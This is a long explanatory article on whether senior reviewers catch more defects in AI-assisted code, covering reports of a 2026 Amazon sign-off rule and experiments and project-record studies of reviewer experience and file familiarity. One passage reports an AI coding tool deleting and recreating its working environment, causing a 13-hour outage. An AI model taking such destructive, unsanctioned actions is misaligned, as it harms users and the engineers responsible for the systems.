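# Do senior reviewers catch more errors in AI-generated code?

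## What is senior sign-off for AI-assisted code, and where did the idea come from?

Senior sign-off for AI-assisted code is a rule that if a programmer uses an AI tool to write any of a software change, a higher-ranking engineer must read and approve it before it can go ahead. Companies that consider such a rule hope that senior engineers will catch errors that other readers miss. The idea drew wide coverage in March 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Amazon had such a rule, which Amazon denied.

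Senior sign-off is a form of code review, in which someone other than the author reads a proposed code change before the project accepts it. Programmers reviewed each other's code for decades before AI could write any, and researchers have studied the practice since the 1970s. Few studies directly test whether senior reviewers find more faults in AI-written code. Most of the evidence comes from studies of related questions, some of which measure defects found, while others measure time, comments or opinions. The choice of reviewer also matters outside software companies. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge unaided, and any such method that involves a person needs a way to choose that person.

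### From author to customer

In a hypothetical example, an online shop's checkout page promises next-day delivery on public holidays, when no vans run. To fix this, a programmer describes the problem to an AI assistant, which produces forty lines of code. She changes a few of them, tries out the program, and submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change that other people can read and discuss before it joins the project. This is an AI-assisted change because she submitted it herself. If an AI system had written and submitted the code largely on its own, it would be an agent-authored change.

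A reviewer opens the request and compares the new lines with the old ones. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) describes the next part as a loop. The reviewer either accepts the code or sends it back with suggestions, and the author revises it. This repeats until the reviewer is satisfied, with at least one round and no maximum. Suppose the reviewer here asks what happens when a holiday falls on a Sunday and the vans stay in on Monday instead. The code does not handle that case, so the author fixes it. The reviewer then approves the change, it joins the main body of code, and the company releases it to customers.

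Suppose also that the new code gives customers in another time zone the wrong date, and nobody notices. This is a defect, a fault that makes code behave wrongly or insecurely. A badly chosen variable name does not count, because it is a matter of style. A defect that passes review and enters the product is called an escaped defect, and senior sign-off is meant to reduce their number.

Formal code review dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM published a procedure for code inspections. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a paper arguing that AI agents now supersede human inspection, lists Fagan's stages as planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up, and reports that they took up to three percent of a project's total effort. Modern review is lighter. It is usually done through a software tool, without a meeting, and often involves only the author and one reviewer.

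The usual rules about who may approve a code change do not mention rank. *Best Practices for working with Pull Requests in Amazon CodeCatalyst*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), repeats the common norm that at least one other person should review and approve every change. Google also requires another engineer to confirm that the code does what its author claims, an owner of that part of the code to agree to it, and someone with a certificate in writing readable code to approve it. Greiler points out in *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast* that this certificate is easier to get than a promotion, and that requiring senior approval can easily overload senior staff.

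The practice of checking some authors' code more closely than others' predates AI-assisted code. Beller and colleagues looked for open-source projects that reviewed every change. Among more than 30 that claimed to do some review, they found two that reviewed everything. Many well-known projects, including LibreOffice, mostly reviewed code from new developers. Senior sign-off applies similar scrutiny to code written with AI, a newer unproven source, and also requires the reviewer to be senior.

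### Rank, skill and knowing the files

"Senior" can refer to three things that often, but not always, go together. From here on, seniority means job rank or years of professional work. Expertise means demonstrated skill at the task, such as finding security faults. File familiarity means having written or reviewed the files that a change touches.

Ruth, an invented engineer, has nineteen years of experience and ranks just below director. She has worked mostly on databases and is very good at spotting the faults that arise when two parts of a program write to the same record at once. She has never opened the files that work out delivery dates. If she reviewed the holiday change, she would be as senior a reviewer as the company can offer, but her expertise is in a different kind of fault and she would have no familiarity with the files. A colleague two years out of university who wrote half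 of those files may know at once that the time-zone conversion happens somewhere else and that the new code skips it. Ruth would probably be a much better choice to review a change to how the shop stores orders. A rule based on rank would treat her as equally qualified to review both changes.

File familiarity needs its own term because it can change quickly while a reviewer's rank stays the same. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that code authors at Microsoft judged 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer had no earlier exposure to that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. These figures measure opinion, not defects found, but the increase happens too quickly for promotion to explain it. Some projects include familiarity in their review rules. The Chromium browser project's *Code Reviews* asks code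 authors to choose reviewers who know the relevant area and requires approval from an owner of each directory the change touches.

### Counting what a reviewer finds

To say that one reviewer catches more than another, one needs a number. The most useful one is the detection rate, the share of the defects present in a change that a reviewer finds:

detection rate = defects found ÷ defects present

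If a change contains 10 defects and the reviewer finds 6, the detection rate is 60%. The other 4 get through unless a test or a second reader catches them. The rate counts all defects equally, so a reviewer who finds six small wording faults in receipts but misses the one defect that takes down the checkout still scores well. It also ignores false alarms, which take up the author's time.

The second number is hard to get, because a company knows what its reviewers reported and later learns about some of what they missed, but seldom knows how many defects a change contained to begin with. Experimenters get round this by seeding defects, which means putting known faults into the code on purpose. Researchers have also used several other measures. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that early research on inspections used both the percentage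 of all defects found and the number found per thousand lines of code. The number per thousand lines is much easier to collect, but it is little use for judging a reviewer unless one knows how faulty the code was. Six defects found in two thousand lines come to three per thousand, whether the code contained six or sixty.

The share of review comments that point to defects can mislead in a similar way. Czerwonka and colleagues wrote that only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft indicate a possible defect, and the title of their paper turns this into the claim that reviews do not find bugs. The blog Entropic Thoughts, in *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, correctly objects that the figure has no bearing on the detection rate. Suppose reviewers leave 40 comments on a large change, and 6 of them, or 15%, each name a different real defect. The reviewers found every defect if the change had 6,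 but only a tenth of them if it had 60.

Such shares do describe how reviewers spend their effort, and most of it goes on something other than defects. Beller and colleagues compared the code first submitted with the code finally accepted in two open-source projects, ConQAT (a tool for monitoring software quality) and GROMACS (which simulates molecular motion). They sorted more than 1,400 changes by hand. About 25% altered how the software functioned, and the rest made the code easier to understand or maintain. The functional share was 19% in their broad sample from ConQAT, about 25% in a sample of its most recent tasks, and 31% in GROMACS. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, had found nearly the same split in nine industrial and 23 student reviews. They used "defect" more broadly, to cover anything worth fixing, and 75% of what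 the reviewers found did not affect the software's visible functionality.

People also value code review for reasons other than finding defects. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments. Finding defects was the main motive people gave, but the reviews were less about defects than they expected. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code, kept the team aware of its members' work, and produced alternative solutions. But *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) cites two surveys in which removing functional defects ranked third among the reasons for review.

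A company could therefore have good reasons to send juniors' work to senior colleagues even if the seniors caught no extra defects. The juniors might learn from the comments, and the code might be easier to maintain five years later. But the argument for senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes in particular has been that it prevents failures, which depends on seniors catching a larger share of defects.

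### Amazon, March 2026

Amazon and the Financial Times had already disagreed about AI and outages. The newspaper had reported that in mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let an AI coding tool called Kiro make changes, and the tool deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. A cost calculator that customers use was down for 13 hours. Amazon called this an extremely limited event. According to GeekWire, Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false", and a spokesperson later said the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

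*Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* (Canadian Occupational Safety) gives the reported figures for the March outages on Amazon's retail site. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and the fault produced about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. A second outage on 5 March lasted nearly six hours and reportedly led to another 6.3 million lost orders. Shoppers could not pay, see prices or open their accounts, and Amazon attributed the outage to an erroneous "software code deployment". In all, the site had four high-severity incidents within a week, according to a Financial Times report cited by Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*.

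Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the systems behind the shop, then turned a weekly operations meeting on Tuesday 10 March into a "deep dive" on the outages and asked staff to attend the normally optional meeting. The Financial Times, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, had seen his email and a briefing note. By its account, the note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius" (a single fault did widespread damage) and included "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The contributing causes it listed included new uses of generative AI for which the company had not yet fully worked out safeguards. The newspaper also reported that, under the plan in the note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Ars Technica also ran the story, as *After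 outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a headline that presents the rule as settled.

Amazon disputed most of this within a day. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported on 11 March that Amazon had told Fortune that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon published a statement the same day, its second public correction of the Financial Times in three weeks (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*). The statement calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools "false" and adds that the newspaper had corrected some of its first assertions. Amazon writes that the one AI-related incident happened when an engineer followed inaccurate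 advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and that Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than they should have.

Both sides agree that the outages happened, that the meeting took place, and that an AI tool played some part in one incident. They disagree about how large a part AI played overall and whether the sign-off rule ever existed. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that someone deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from the meeting document before the meeting began. The newspaper had viewed both versions. The deletion suggests that people inside Amazon disagreed about what caused the outages or how to describe the cause, but it does not show which version was accurate.

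On the second point, the denials may be narrower than they sound. Amazon told Canadian Occupational Safety that it was inaccurate to suggest that junior and mid-level engineers now need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. A stricter approval rule for all changes to important systems, whether or not AI helped write the code, would be consistent with both that denial and Amazon's own statement. Several outlets, citing internal documents, reported such a rule. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers would have to get additional approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". NDTV, drawing on a Business Insider report, described the approval requirement as two reviews for each change, without specifying the reviewers' seniority.

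The senior sign-off rule may have been in an early draft of the measures but not the final version, or the newspaper may have misread a line in the note. Either way, the rule is best treated as a reported proposal, not as evidence that Amazon tried senior sign-off and found that it worked. Amazon also doesn't appear to have published any results from the 90-day reset, which would have ended around the middle of June.

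The one incident that both sides connect with AI is an awkward example for supporters of the rule. By Amazon's account, the problem was bad advice, and there was no AI-written code for a senior engineer to review. The person best placed to stop it was someone who knew that the wiki page was out of date. That might have been a senior engineer, but it might as easily have been whoever had last worked on the system, in which case familiarity with the file would have helped more than seniority.

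Amazon's later guidance mentions review only in passing. In October 2026 the company published a memo to its software engineers, which Terkowitz (2026) introduces in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo favors judging engineers by long-term outcomes and calls measures such as the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed", though it says they correlate well with results for now. The same criticism applies to sign-off, because a count of senior approvals doesn't measure how many defects the reviewers found.

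### What the rule takes for granted

Senior sign-off can only work if two things are true. The first is that senior engineers catch a larger share of the errors than the people who would otherwise read the change. It is not enough that they write better code, design better systems, or find some errors.

The comparison is easy to get wrong because a sign-off rule often adds a reviewer as well as changing the reviewer's rank. In the earlier example, the first reviewer finds 6 of the 10 defects in a change. A second reviewer who also finds 60% of defects, independently of the first, will on average find 2.4 of the remaining 4, bringing the total to 8.4. If both reviewers miss the same defects, the second adds nothing. Neither calculation depends on the reviewers' rank, so if a company adds senior sign-off to ordinary review and then has fewer outages, the improvement may come only from having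 a second reviewer.

The second assumption is that senior engineers have enough time to use their ability. Suppose Ruth finds 8 out of 10 defects in code she knows well when she has an hour, but only 4 when she has ten minutes, while a mid-level colleague finds 6 in an hour. The rule helps if it gives Ruth an hour for each change. If it sends her so many changes that each gets ten minutes, the shop would do better to leave the review to the colleague. Senior reviewers may also pay too little attention because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Seniority doesn't obviously protect against this. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that people who supervise AI soon stop paying attention, telling The Register that "humans are not terribly consistent," in remarks repeated by The Next Web.

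## Do experienced reviewers find more defects in controlled experiments?

An experiment can test the first assumption, that senior engineers catch a larger share of the errors. Researchers have many people separately review the same code, which contains seeded or known defects, and compare their detection rates.

Controlled experiments are the cleanest test available because everyone reviews the same code. In a company, senior engineers may get the riskiest changes. They might then find more defects than their colleagues only because their changes contain more, or miss more because the defects are harder to see. An experiment removes that problem, but it can't randomly assign experience. People who have programmed for many years may differ from beginners in other ways. For example, they may have stayed in the field because they were good at it. So even a good experiment can show only a correlation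 between experience and defect detection, which may have another cause.

Controlled experiments on code review need hours of work from people whose time is expensive. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) examined 139 papers published up to 2019 and found that researchers had mostly evaluated new aids for reviewers without human subjects. The experiments most relevant to reviewer experience date from 1985 to 2021 and used only human-written code. An experiment with AI-written code followed in 2026.

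### Security faults

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known security vulnerabilities (cross-site scripting, cross-site request forgery and SQL injection). None of the developers found all seven, and the researchers concluded that more experience does not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate or effective.

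They also found that developers who reported more real vulnerabilities tended to report more false ones. Reviewers' detection rates may therefore differ partly because some reviewers are more willing to report a suspected vulnerability.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment with 146 people recruited online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' vacations. The researchers wrote the code so nobody would already know it, and they did not tell participants that the study was about security. Every version contained one ordinary bug and one vulnerability. The vulnerability was an SQL injection for 80 participants. The other 66 reviewed code that accepted negative numbers, so an employee could "buy" minus five days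 of vacation and be paid for them.

Detection depended heavily on the type of vulnerability. On first reading, 52 of the 80 found the SQL injection (65%), while 14 of the 66 found the negative-number fault (21%). The detection rate was about three times as high for the SQL injection. Braz and colleagues describe the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Both faults occur because the program accepts user input without checking it, but only SQL injection appears in textbooks.

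Braz and colleagues fitted a statistical model with 24 variables to see what else predicted whether participants found the vulnerability. Years of experience in professional development, Java or databases did not. The database result is a little surprising because SQL injection is a fault in a database query, but the model also included participants who had read the other version. Two habits did predict detection: how often participants reviewed code and how actively they thought about vulnerabilities when writing it. The coefficient for reviewing implies that each step up a scale from "not at all" to "daily or more often" multiplied the odds of detection by about 2.6, with a wide margin of error from roughly 1.2 to 5.9.

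Testing 23 background variables at the usual 5% level will produce about one significant result by chance, so the two habits need confirming in another sample. With so many variables and only 146 people, the model could also easily miss a real effect of years of experience. But the finding about habits fits participants' explanations. Those who caught the SQL injection mostly said it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. In simpler comparisons within the SQL injection group, familiarity with vulnerabilities, security training and keeping up to date were all associated with finding it.

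About half the participants found the ordinary bug, but they were not detectably better at finding the vulnerability than those who missed it, a further hint that skill is specific to the type of defect. Inattention alone does not explain the missed vulnerabilities, because 60 people still failed to find theirs after being warned that the code contained one.

### Defects spread over several places

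Reviewers can spot some defects by reading a single line, but others only by keeping two distant pieces of code in mind at once. Suppose one file defines a command that moves a column and takes the old position first, then the new one, but another file gives it the new position first. Each file looks correct on its own. Researchers call such defects "delocalized", and finding them might depend on working memory, which holds information for a short time while a person uses it.

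*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) tested this idea in an experiment. Fifty developers, nearly all professionals, reviewed one small and two larger changes to jEdit, a text editor none of them had contributed to. The changes contained 22 defects, most of them seeded, and six of the 22 were delocalized. Afterwards, 45 of the developers took a memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing arithmetic.

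The researchers also measured reviewers' years of professional work and other characteristics. The table gives the correlation between five of these and the number of defects found.

| | All defects | Delocalized defects | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Professional development experience | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| How often they review code | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
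| Working memory score | 0.05 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Experience with Java | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The measure is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. Leaving ties aside, a value of 0.24 means that in about 62% of pairs of these reviewers, the one with more professional experience found more defects, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Working memory helped only with delocalized defects. Baum and colleagues see this as good news for teams, since people with average memories can still be useful reviewers. The row on professional experience is more relevant to senior sign-off, because it shows a small advantage for both types of defect. The correlation is a little over two standard errors from zero, so it may well be real. But the researchers had not set out to test it, and experience was one of about a dozen factors they recorded. When they built models to predict how many defects a person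 would find, professional experience did not improve the predictions enough to be included. Time spent did, although more careful people may simply take longer.

The size of the change mattered a great deal. The same reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the larger ones. Both sizes of change included swapped values, like those in the column example, which allows a closer comparison. In the small change, 38 of 50 people noticed the swap. One of the two swaps in a larger change was noticed by 9 of the 25 people who read that change first.

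### Older evidence in favor of experience

The best experimental support for senior reviewers comes from the 1980s. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) tested 42 students and 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, a contractor. They used four small programs containing a total of 34 faults, some seeded and some left by the original programmers. Each person searched three of the programs, using a different method for each. One method was code reading, in which people worked out what a program did from its code and compared this with its specification. In the other two, they ran the program on test data.

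Basili and Selby sorted the professionals into three levels of expertise. The eight "advanced" people averaged 15 years of experience, the eleven "intermediate" ones about 11, and the thirteen "junior" ones about 6. The advanced group found more faults than either of the others. They also found a significantly higher percentage of the faults present than the juniors did, but on this measure their difference from the intermediate group was not statistically significant. Intermediate and junior professionals did not differ on either measure, although their average experience differed by nearly five years.

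This is real evidence that the most expert people find more faults, but the comparison pools all three methods, and two thirds of the sessions were testing rather than code review. The levels were also based on more than years of experience. They took into account degree background and the opinion of each person's manager, who presumably knew who was good at the work. Years of experience overlapped so much between levels that one junior had 13.5 years while someone in the advanced group had 9.5. Basili and Selby found a correlation of 0.22 between years alone and faults found, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in results.

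Among the professionals, the three levels of expertise did not differ in the number of faults found per hour. Across all 74 people, years of experience correlated at 0.41 with faults found per hour, but this figure mixes students with professionals, who worked in different programming languages and settings.

A wider gap in experience gives a clearer result. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (Feitelson, 2015) describes an experiment by McMeekin and colleagues in which 36 students and 26 professionals inspected code using three reading techniques. The professionals found about twice as many defects as the students, while the technique used made no significant difference.

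Results like that one support the view that a review depends more on who does it than on the procedure they follow. In *The effectiveness of software development technical reviews*, Sauer, Jeffery and colleagues (2000) based this view on a behavioral theory of group performance. They treated expertise as a key driver of the outcome and drew up propositions for later researchers to test, but reported no new measurements. The view does not hold for every procedure. The professionals in Basili and Selby's study found 16 percentage points more of the faults by reading code than by testing, a larger and more certain difference than any between levels of expertise.

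This argument supports choosing reviewers for their expertise, not their seniority, so a company could accept it and still pick someone with four years in the job over someone with nineteen.

### Years and skill

So professionals clearly outperform students, and the most expert professionals outperform the least expert, but years of work predict little or nothing among professionals. Feitelson's review helps explain how all of this can be true. He asks whether students can stand in for professionals in experiments, and concludes that researchers should worry less about whether someone is a student or a professional and more about what each person can do.

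He calls years of experience an easily measured stand-in for proficiency, which also depends on talent, training and deliberate practice. Differences between individuals can easily be large enough to hide the effect of a few extra years. In a 1968 study of debugging by Sackman and colleagues, the ratio between the best and worst performance reached 28 to 1 in one case. Sonnentag compared excellent software professionals with more ordinary ones and found that they differed in several ways, but not in years of experience.

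Experience also seems to help less as it accumulates. Sackman and colleagues found that aptitude test scores predicted the performance of trainees but not of professionals with an average of seven years' experience. Feitelson connects this and similar results with the "laws of practice", under which additional experience helps a beginner much more than a veteran. As a rough model, if every doubling of experience added the same amount of skill, going from one year to two would help as much as going from ten to twenty.

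The largest gain in defect detection is between students and professionals, but a senior sign-off rule usually replaces a reviewer who has perhaps five years of experience with one who has fifteen. The evidence is weakest for that comparison. The main exception is Basili and Selby's advanced group, whose members were chosen partly on their managers' judgment.

Experience may also fail to carry over to unfamiliar methods or code. Feitelson cites a comparison in which professionals wrote no better code than students when both used a method new to them. In an experiment by Soloway and Ehrlich, advanced programmers lost most of their advantage over novices when programs broke the usual conventions. A reviewer with nineteen years of experience may have had very little practice at finding the type of defect in the code under review.

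His remaining explanation, that the tasks in experiments are often too simple to show what experts can do, fits the review experiments only if "simple" means that the code was short and self-contained. Participants could find the defects without knowing how the rest of the system behaved, so an engineer could not benefit from remembering, for example, which part of a payment system had failed three years earlier. The tasks were not easy, however. Nobody found all seven vulnerabilities in the 2013 study, and Baum's reviewers missed nearly two thirds of the defects in the larger changes, so an expert had plenty of room to do better.

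### How large an effect could the experiments miss?

A failure to find an effect means little if the study was too small to find it. For a correlation *r*, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level is approximately

people needed ≈ 3 + (2.8 ÷ artanh *r*)²

where artanh *r* is close to *r* itself when the correlation is small. If the true correlation between years and defects found is 0.22, the figure from Basili and Selby, an experiment needs about 160 people. One with 30 people, like the 2013 study, would detect it only about one time in five. That study is good evidence that experience doesn't guarantee a good review, and weak evidence that it makes no difference.

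The 2021 experiment had nearly enough people, but each had only one vulnerability to find, which is a crude measure of ability. If the 146 participants were split into a more experienced half and a less experienced half, the detection rates would have to differ by about 23 percentage points to give the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company would value an improvement half that size. The researchers also recorded years of experience in bands, and the top band included everyone above about 11 years, so they could not separate a reviewer with 12 years from one with 30.

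Dropout and self-selection can also hide an effect. Of the 92 people who started Baum's experiment, 42 did not finish all three reviews. The dropouts had less practice at reviewing and had done worse on the small change. Losing weaker reviewers makes the rest more alike, which tends to shrink any correlation between experience and results. The volunteers were probably keener than average to begin with, since the task was long and the only money on offer was three lottery prizes.

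Most of these problems make the experiments more likely to miss a real benefit of experience, so the results don't show that years of experience are worthless. A small advantage fits the figures better than none. A large one is harder to reconcile with them, at least among working professionals, because the relationship between years of experience and defects found is a little over 0.2 in both Baum's data and Basili and Selby's, though on different scales.

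The code in the experiments also had far more defects than real changes usually contain. One of Baum's participants remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". With nine or ten defects in a change, a reviewer soon learns that searching is worthwhile, so these experiments could not show whether senior engineers are better at staying alert through a long run of mostly correct code.

The most important difference is file familiarity. Braz's team wrote new code so that no participant would have an advantage from knowing it, and Baum's chose a program that few participants were likely to know. This let them study experience by itself. In a company, though, the longest-serving engineers have often written or reviewed much of the code. If they caught the most defects, their knowledge of the files could be the whole reason.

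## What do project records show about which reviewers catch bugs?

Software projects keep records of who reviewed each change and what went wrong afterwards. These reviewers may know the code well, have other work waiting and meet few defects, conditions that the experiments could not reproduce. But the projects did not assign reviewers to changes at random. The number of defects in each change is also unknown, so none of the studies in this section could measure a detection rate. They measured bugs that were discovered later, or how useful reviewers' comments were.

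### From a bug back to its reviewer

Most projects store their code in a version control system, which keeps every accepted change (a "commit") and can show which commit last altered each line. Researchers use this history to trace bugs with a method called SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. They take a commit that fixed a bug, list the lines it deleted or altered, and label the earlier commits that last touched those lines as the source of the bug. Then they find out who approved those earlier commits and count each approval as a review that missed a bug.

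Suppose a programmer at the online shop fixes the wrong delivery dates by correcting one line. SZZ traces that line to the holiday change and records a miss for the reviewer of that change. If the programmer instead adds a call to the time-zone conversion that the holiday change had skipped, the fix alters no old line, so SZZ has nothing to trace and doesn't record the miss.

*SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo et al., 2026) tested this weakness on artificial project histories with predefined right answers, using four SZZ tools in nine configurations. None gave the right answer in any of the 17 cases where the bug came from omitted or deleted code, and none named any commit in the 14 cases where the fix only added code. Artificial histories can't show how often this happens in real projects. But a missing check is also hard for a reviewer to notice, so studies that use plain SZZ may leave out many of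 the most important bugs that reviewers miss.

Tracing can also lead to the wrong commit. If someone re-indents a faulty line, SZZ identifies the re-indenting as the cause of the bug. If a developer renames a function but forgets to update the code that calls it, the fix changes the call, but the renaming caused the bug. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the Linux kernel in which more than 13% of bug-causing commits changed none of the files that their fixes changed.

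Newer methods are better at finding the commits that introduced bugs. Kondo's team gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 79 bug fixes in Java code and asked it to find the commits that had caused the bugs. The code's developers had already identified these commits. Claude Code usually read through the commit history before looking at individual changes. It scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 for the best of ten existing methods. Its score rose to 0.94 after the researchers corrected errors and ambiguities in the test data. The studies of reviewers below date from 2014 to 2023, so none of them used Claude Code.

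### Experience and workload at Mozilla

*Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) applied SZZ to a year of changes at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The data covered 27,270 commits, 28,127 reviews and 469 reviewers. By the paper's count, 54% of the reviews had missed a bug.

That figure is probably too high. Mozilla's records did not separate bugs from requests for new features, so the researchers treated every change as a fix. If someone rewrote a line to add a feature, the line's previous reviewer could be counted as having missed a bug. The researchers also checked 429 of the traced commits by hand and found that 9% had changed only formatting, comments or blank lines. These errors matter less when comparing reviewers, as long as they affect everyone about equally.

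At Mozilla, reviewers who had completed more reviews missed fewer bugs, and reviewers with more requests waiting missed more. Both patterns held for Mozilla as a whole and for each of its three largest parts.

The effects were small, however. If the logarithms in the statistical model were natural logarithms, a reviewer with ten times as many past reviews was about 3 percentage points less likely to miss a bug. A queue ten times as long made a miss about 4 points more likely, and a change with ten times as many lines made it about 23 points more likely. The coefficient for the queue was larger than the one for experience in all four datasets, so a long enough queue could cancel the benefit of experience. The model with these factors explained only 12% to 17% of the variation in misses.

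The Mozilla study measured experience by the number of reviews a person had completed at Mozilla, not by rank or years of work. This measure may also reflect familiarity with the code. The researchers separately counted each person's reviews within the module being changed (a major part of the program, such as Firefox for Android), but in the full data this count overlapped so much with the other factors that they had to leave it out. They could keep it only in the model for Firefox for Android, where reviewers with more experience in the module missed bugs slightly more often. So the study doesn't show whether reviewers improved through general practice or by getting to know one part of the program.

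Mozilla also had a rule that resembled senior sign-off. Changes to core infrastructure, or to the way modules interact, needed a "super review" from one of about 30 people chosen for their experience and broad knowledge of the code. After allowing for size and other factors, changes that needed a super review were about 14 percentage points less likely to contain a missed bug. The difference was about 18 points in Mozilla's largest module, but there was no clear difference in Firefox.

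This is the most encouraging result for senior sign-off in these project records, and it may understate the benefit, since changes to core infrastructure are presumably riskier than most. But super review came on top of ordinary review, so the improvement may have come from having another reader, or from developers taking more care over changes they knew would get a second review.

Two other findings are consistent with Mozilla's. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which modules were more likely to have defects if their reviewers lacked experience in both writing and reviewing code. It also cites a survey of Mozilla's core developers, who agreed almost unanimously that a reviewer's experience affects review quality. The survey measures opinion, though, and most of the respondents were experienced themselves.

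### Does knowing the file help?

The best evidence for file familiarity comes from Microsoft. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird examined about 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews in five projects (Azure, Bing, Exchange, Office and Visual Studio). They asked seven developers to rate comments on their own code, classified another 844 comments themselves, and trained a program to classify the rest as useful or not useful. The program relied mainly on whether the code's author later changed the code within one line of the comment. In a test, developers who had received the comments agreed with 91 of the 105 that the program labeled useful.

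People who had reviewed a file before made useful comments 65% to 71% of the time, depending on the project, compared with 32% to 37% for people reviewing the file for the first time. The share rose until about the fifth review of a file and then leveled off between 70% and 80%. The similar Microsoft figures in the first section probably describe the same finding. Having changed the file before made less difference, 1 to 11 percentage points, and people who had changed it ten times did no better than people who had changed it once.

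Length of service at Microsoft mattered mainly in the first year. In four of the five projects, the share of a reviewer's comments that were useful rose by 5 to 10 percentage points over that year and then stayed roughly level. The fifth, Exchange, showed no steady trend. Bosu and his co-authors concluded that reviewers can be as useful as their senior colleagues after this first year. They measured only time at Microsoft, though, so an engineer who joined with fifteen years of experience elsewhere counted as a newcomer.

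Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, reached a different result. They hand-labeled 2,500 review comments from Nova, one of the most active projects in the OpenDev open-source community. A comment scored zero if the code's author neither accepted it nor promised to deal with it later. Every other comment received the average rating that OpenDev developers gave to examples of its type in a survey with 160 usable responses. For instance, the average rating was 4.5 out of 5 for comments about missing validation and 2.7 for comments about spacing or layout.

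At OpenDev, reviewers' coding experience, measured by the number of files they had submitted to the project as authors, predicted more useful comments. Familiarity with the file, measured by earlier reviews of it and by the share of its lines the reviewer had written, made no detectable difference. Reviewers who had been with the project longer tended to write slightly less useful comments. Turzo and Bosu attribute this to casual contributors who had been around for years but had written little code.

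These effects were small too. A tenfold increase in coding experience added about 0.13 points out of 5, and the whole model explained less than 3% of the variation in scores.

OpenDev's far smaller sample doesn't explain why its results disagree with Microsoft's. At Microsoft, familiarity seemed to raise the share of useful comments from 35% to 70%. The same increase at OpenDev would have raised the average score by about 1.3 points. Even at the upper end of the OpenDev study's margin of error, the score rose by less than 0.1 points for a tenfold increase in earlier reviews of the file. The study would probably have detected an effect as large as Microsoft's, unless nearly all the benefit comes with the first review, a pattern its model could have missed.

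A likelier explanation is that the Microsoft study compared raw percentages. People who had reviewed a file before had probably also spent longer at the company and written more code for the same product, and the study didn't adjust for either. The OpenDev study did adjust for coding experience. Some of the large gap in the Microsoft study may therefore come from knowledge of the whole project rather than of one file.

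The two studies also treated questions differently. Reviewers new to a file tend to ask how it works. Microsoft's developers considered such questions useless because the answers did not improve the code, and this lowered these reviewers' scores. OpenDev's developers rated sample questions 3.9 out of 5, slightly higher than sample comments about logical errors.

The two studies disagree about files, but neither supports choosing reviewers by length of service. Even OpenDev's "coding experience" means work on the project's own code, so an engineer with nineteen years at other companies would start with none.

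A reviewer can also leave useful comments without catching any defects. Suppose one reviewer leaves two comments, both about confusing names, and the author acts on both. Another leaves ten, of which five are questions and five identify real defects. All of the first reviewer's comments are useful and perhaps only half of the second's are, but only the second reviewer caught any defects. A third of the OpenDev comments concerned documentation, and fewer than a fifth concerned functional defects.

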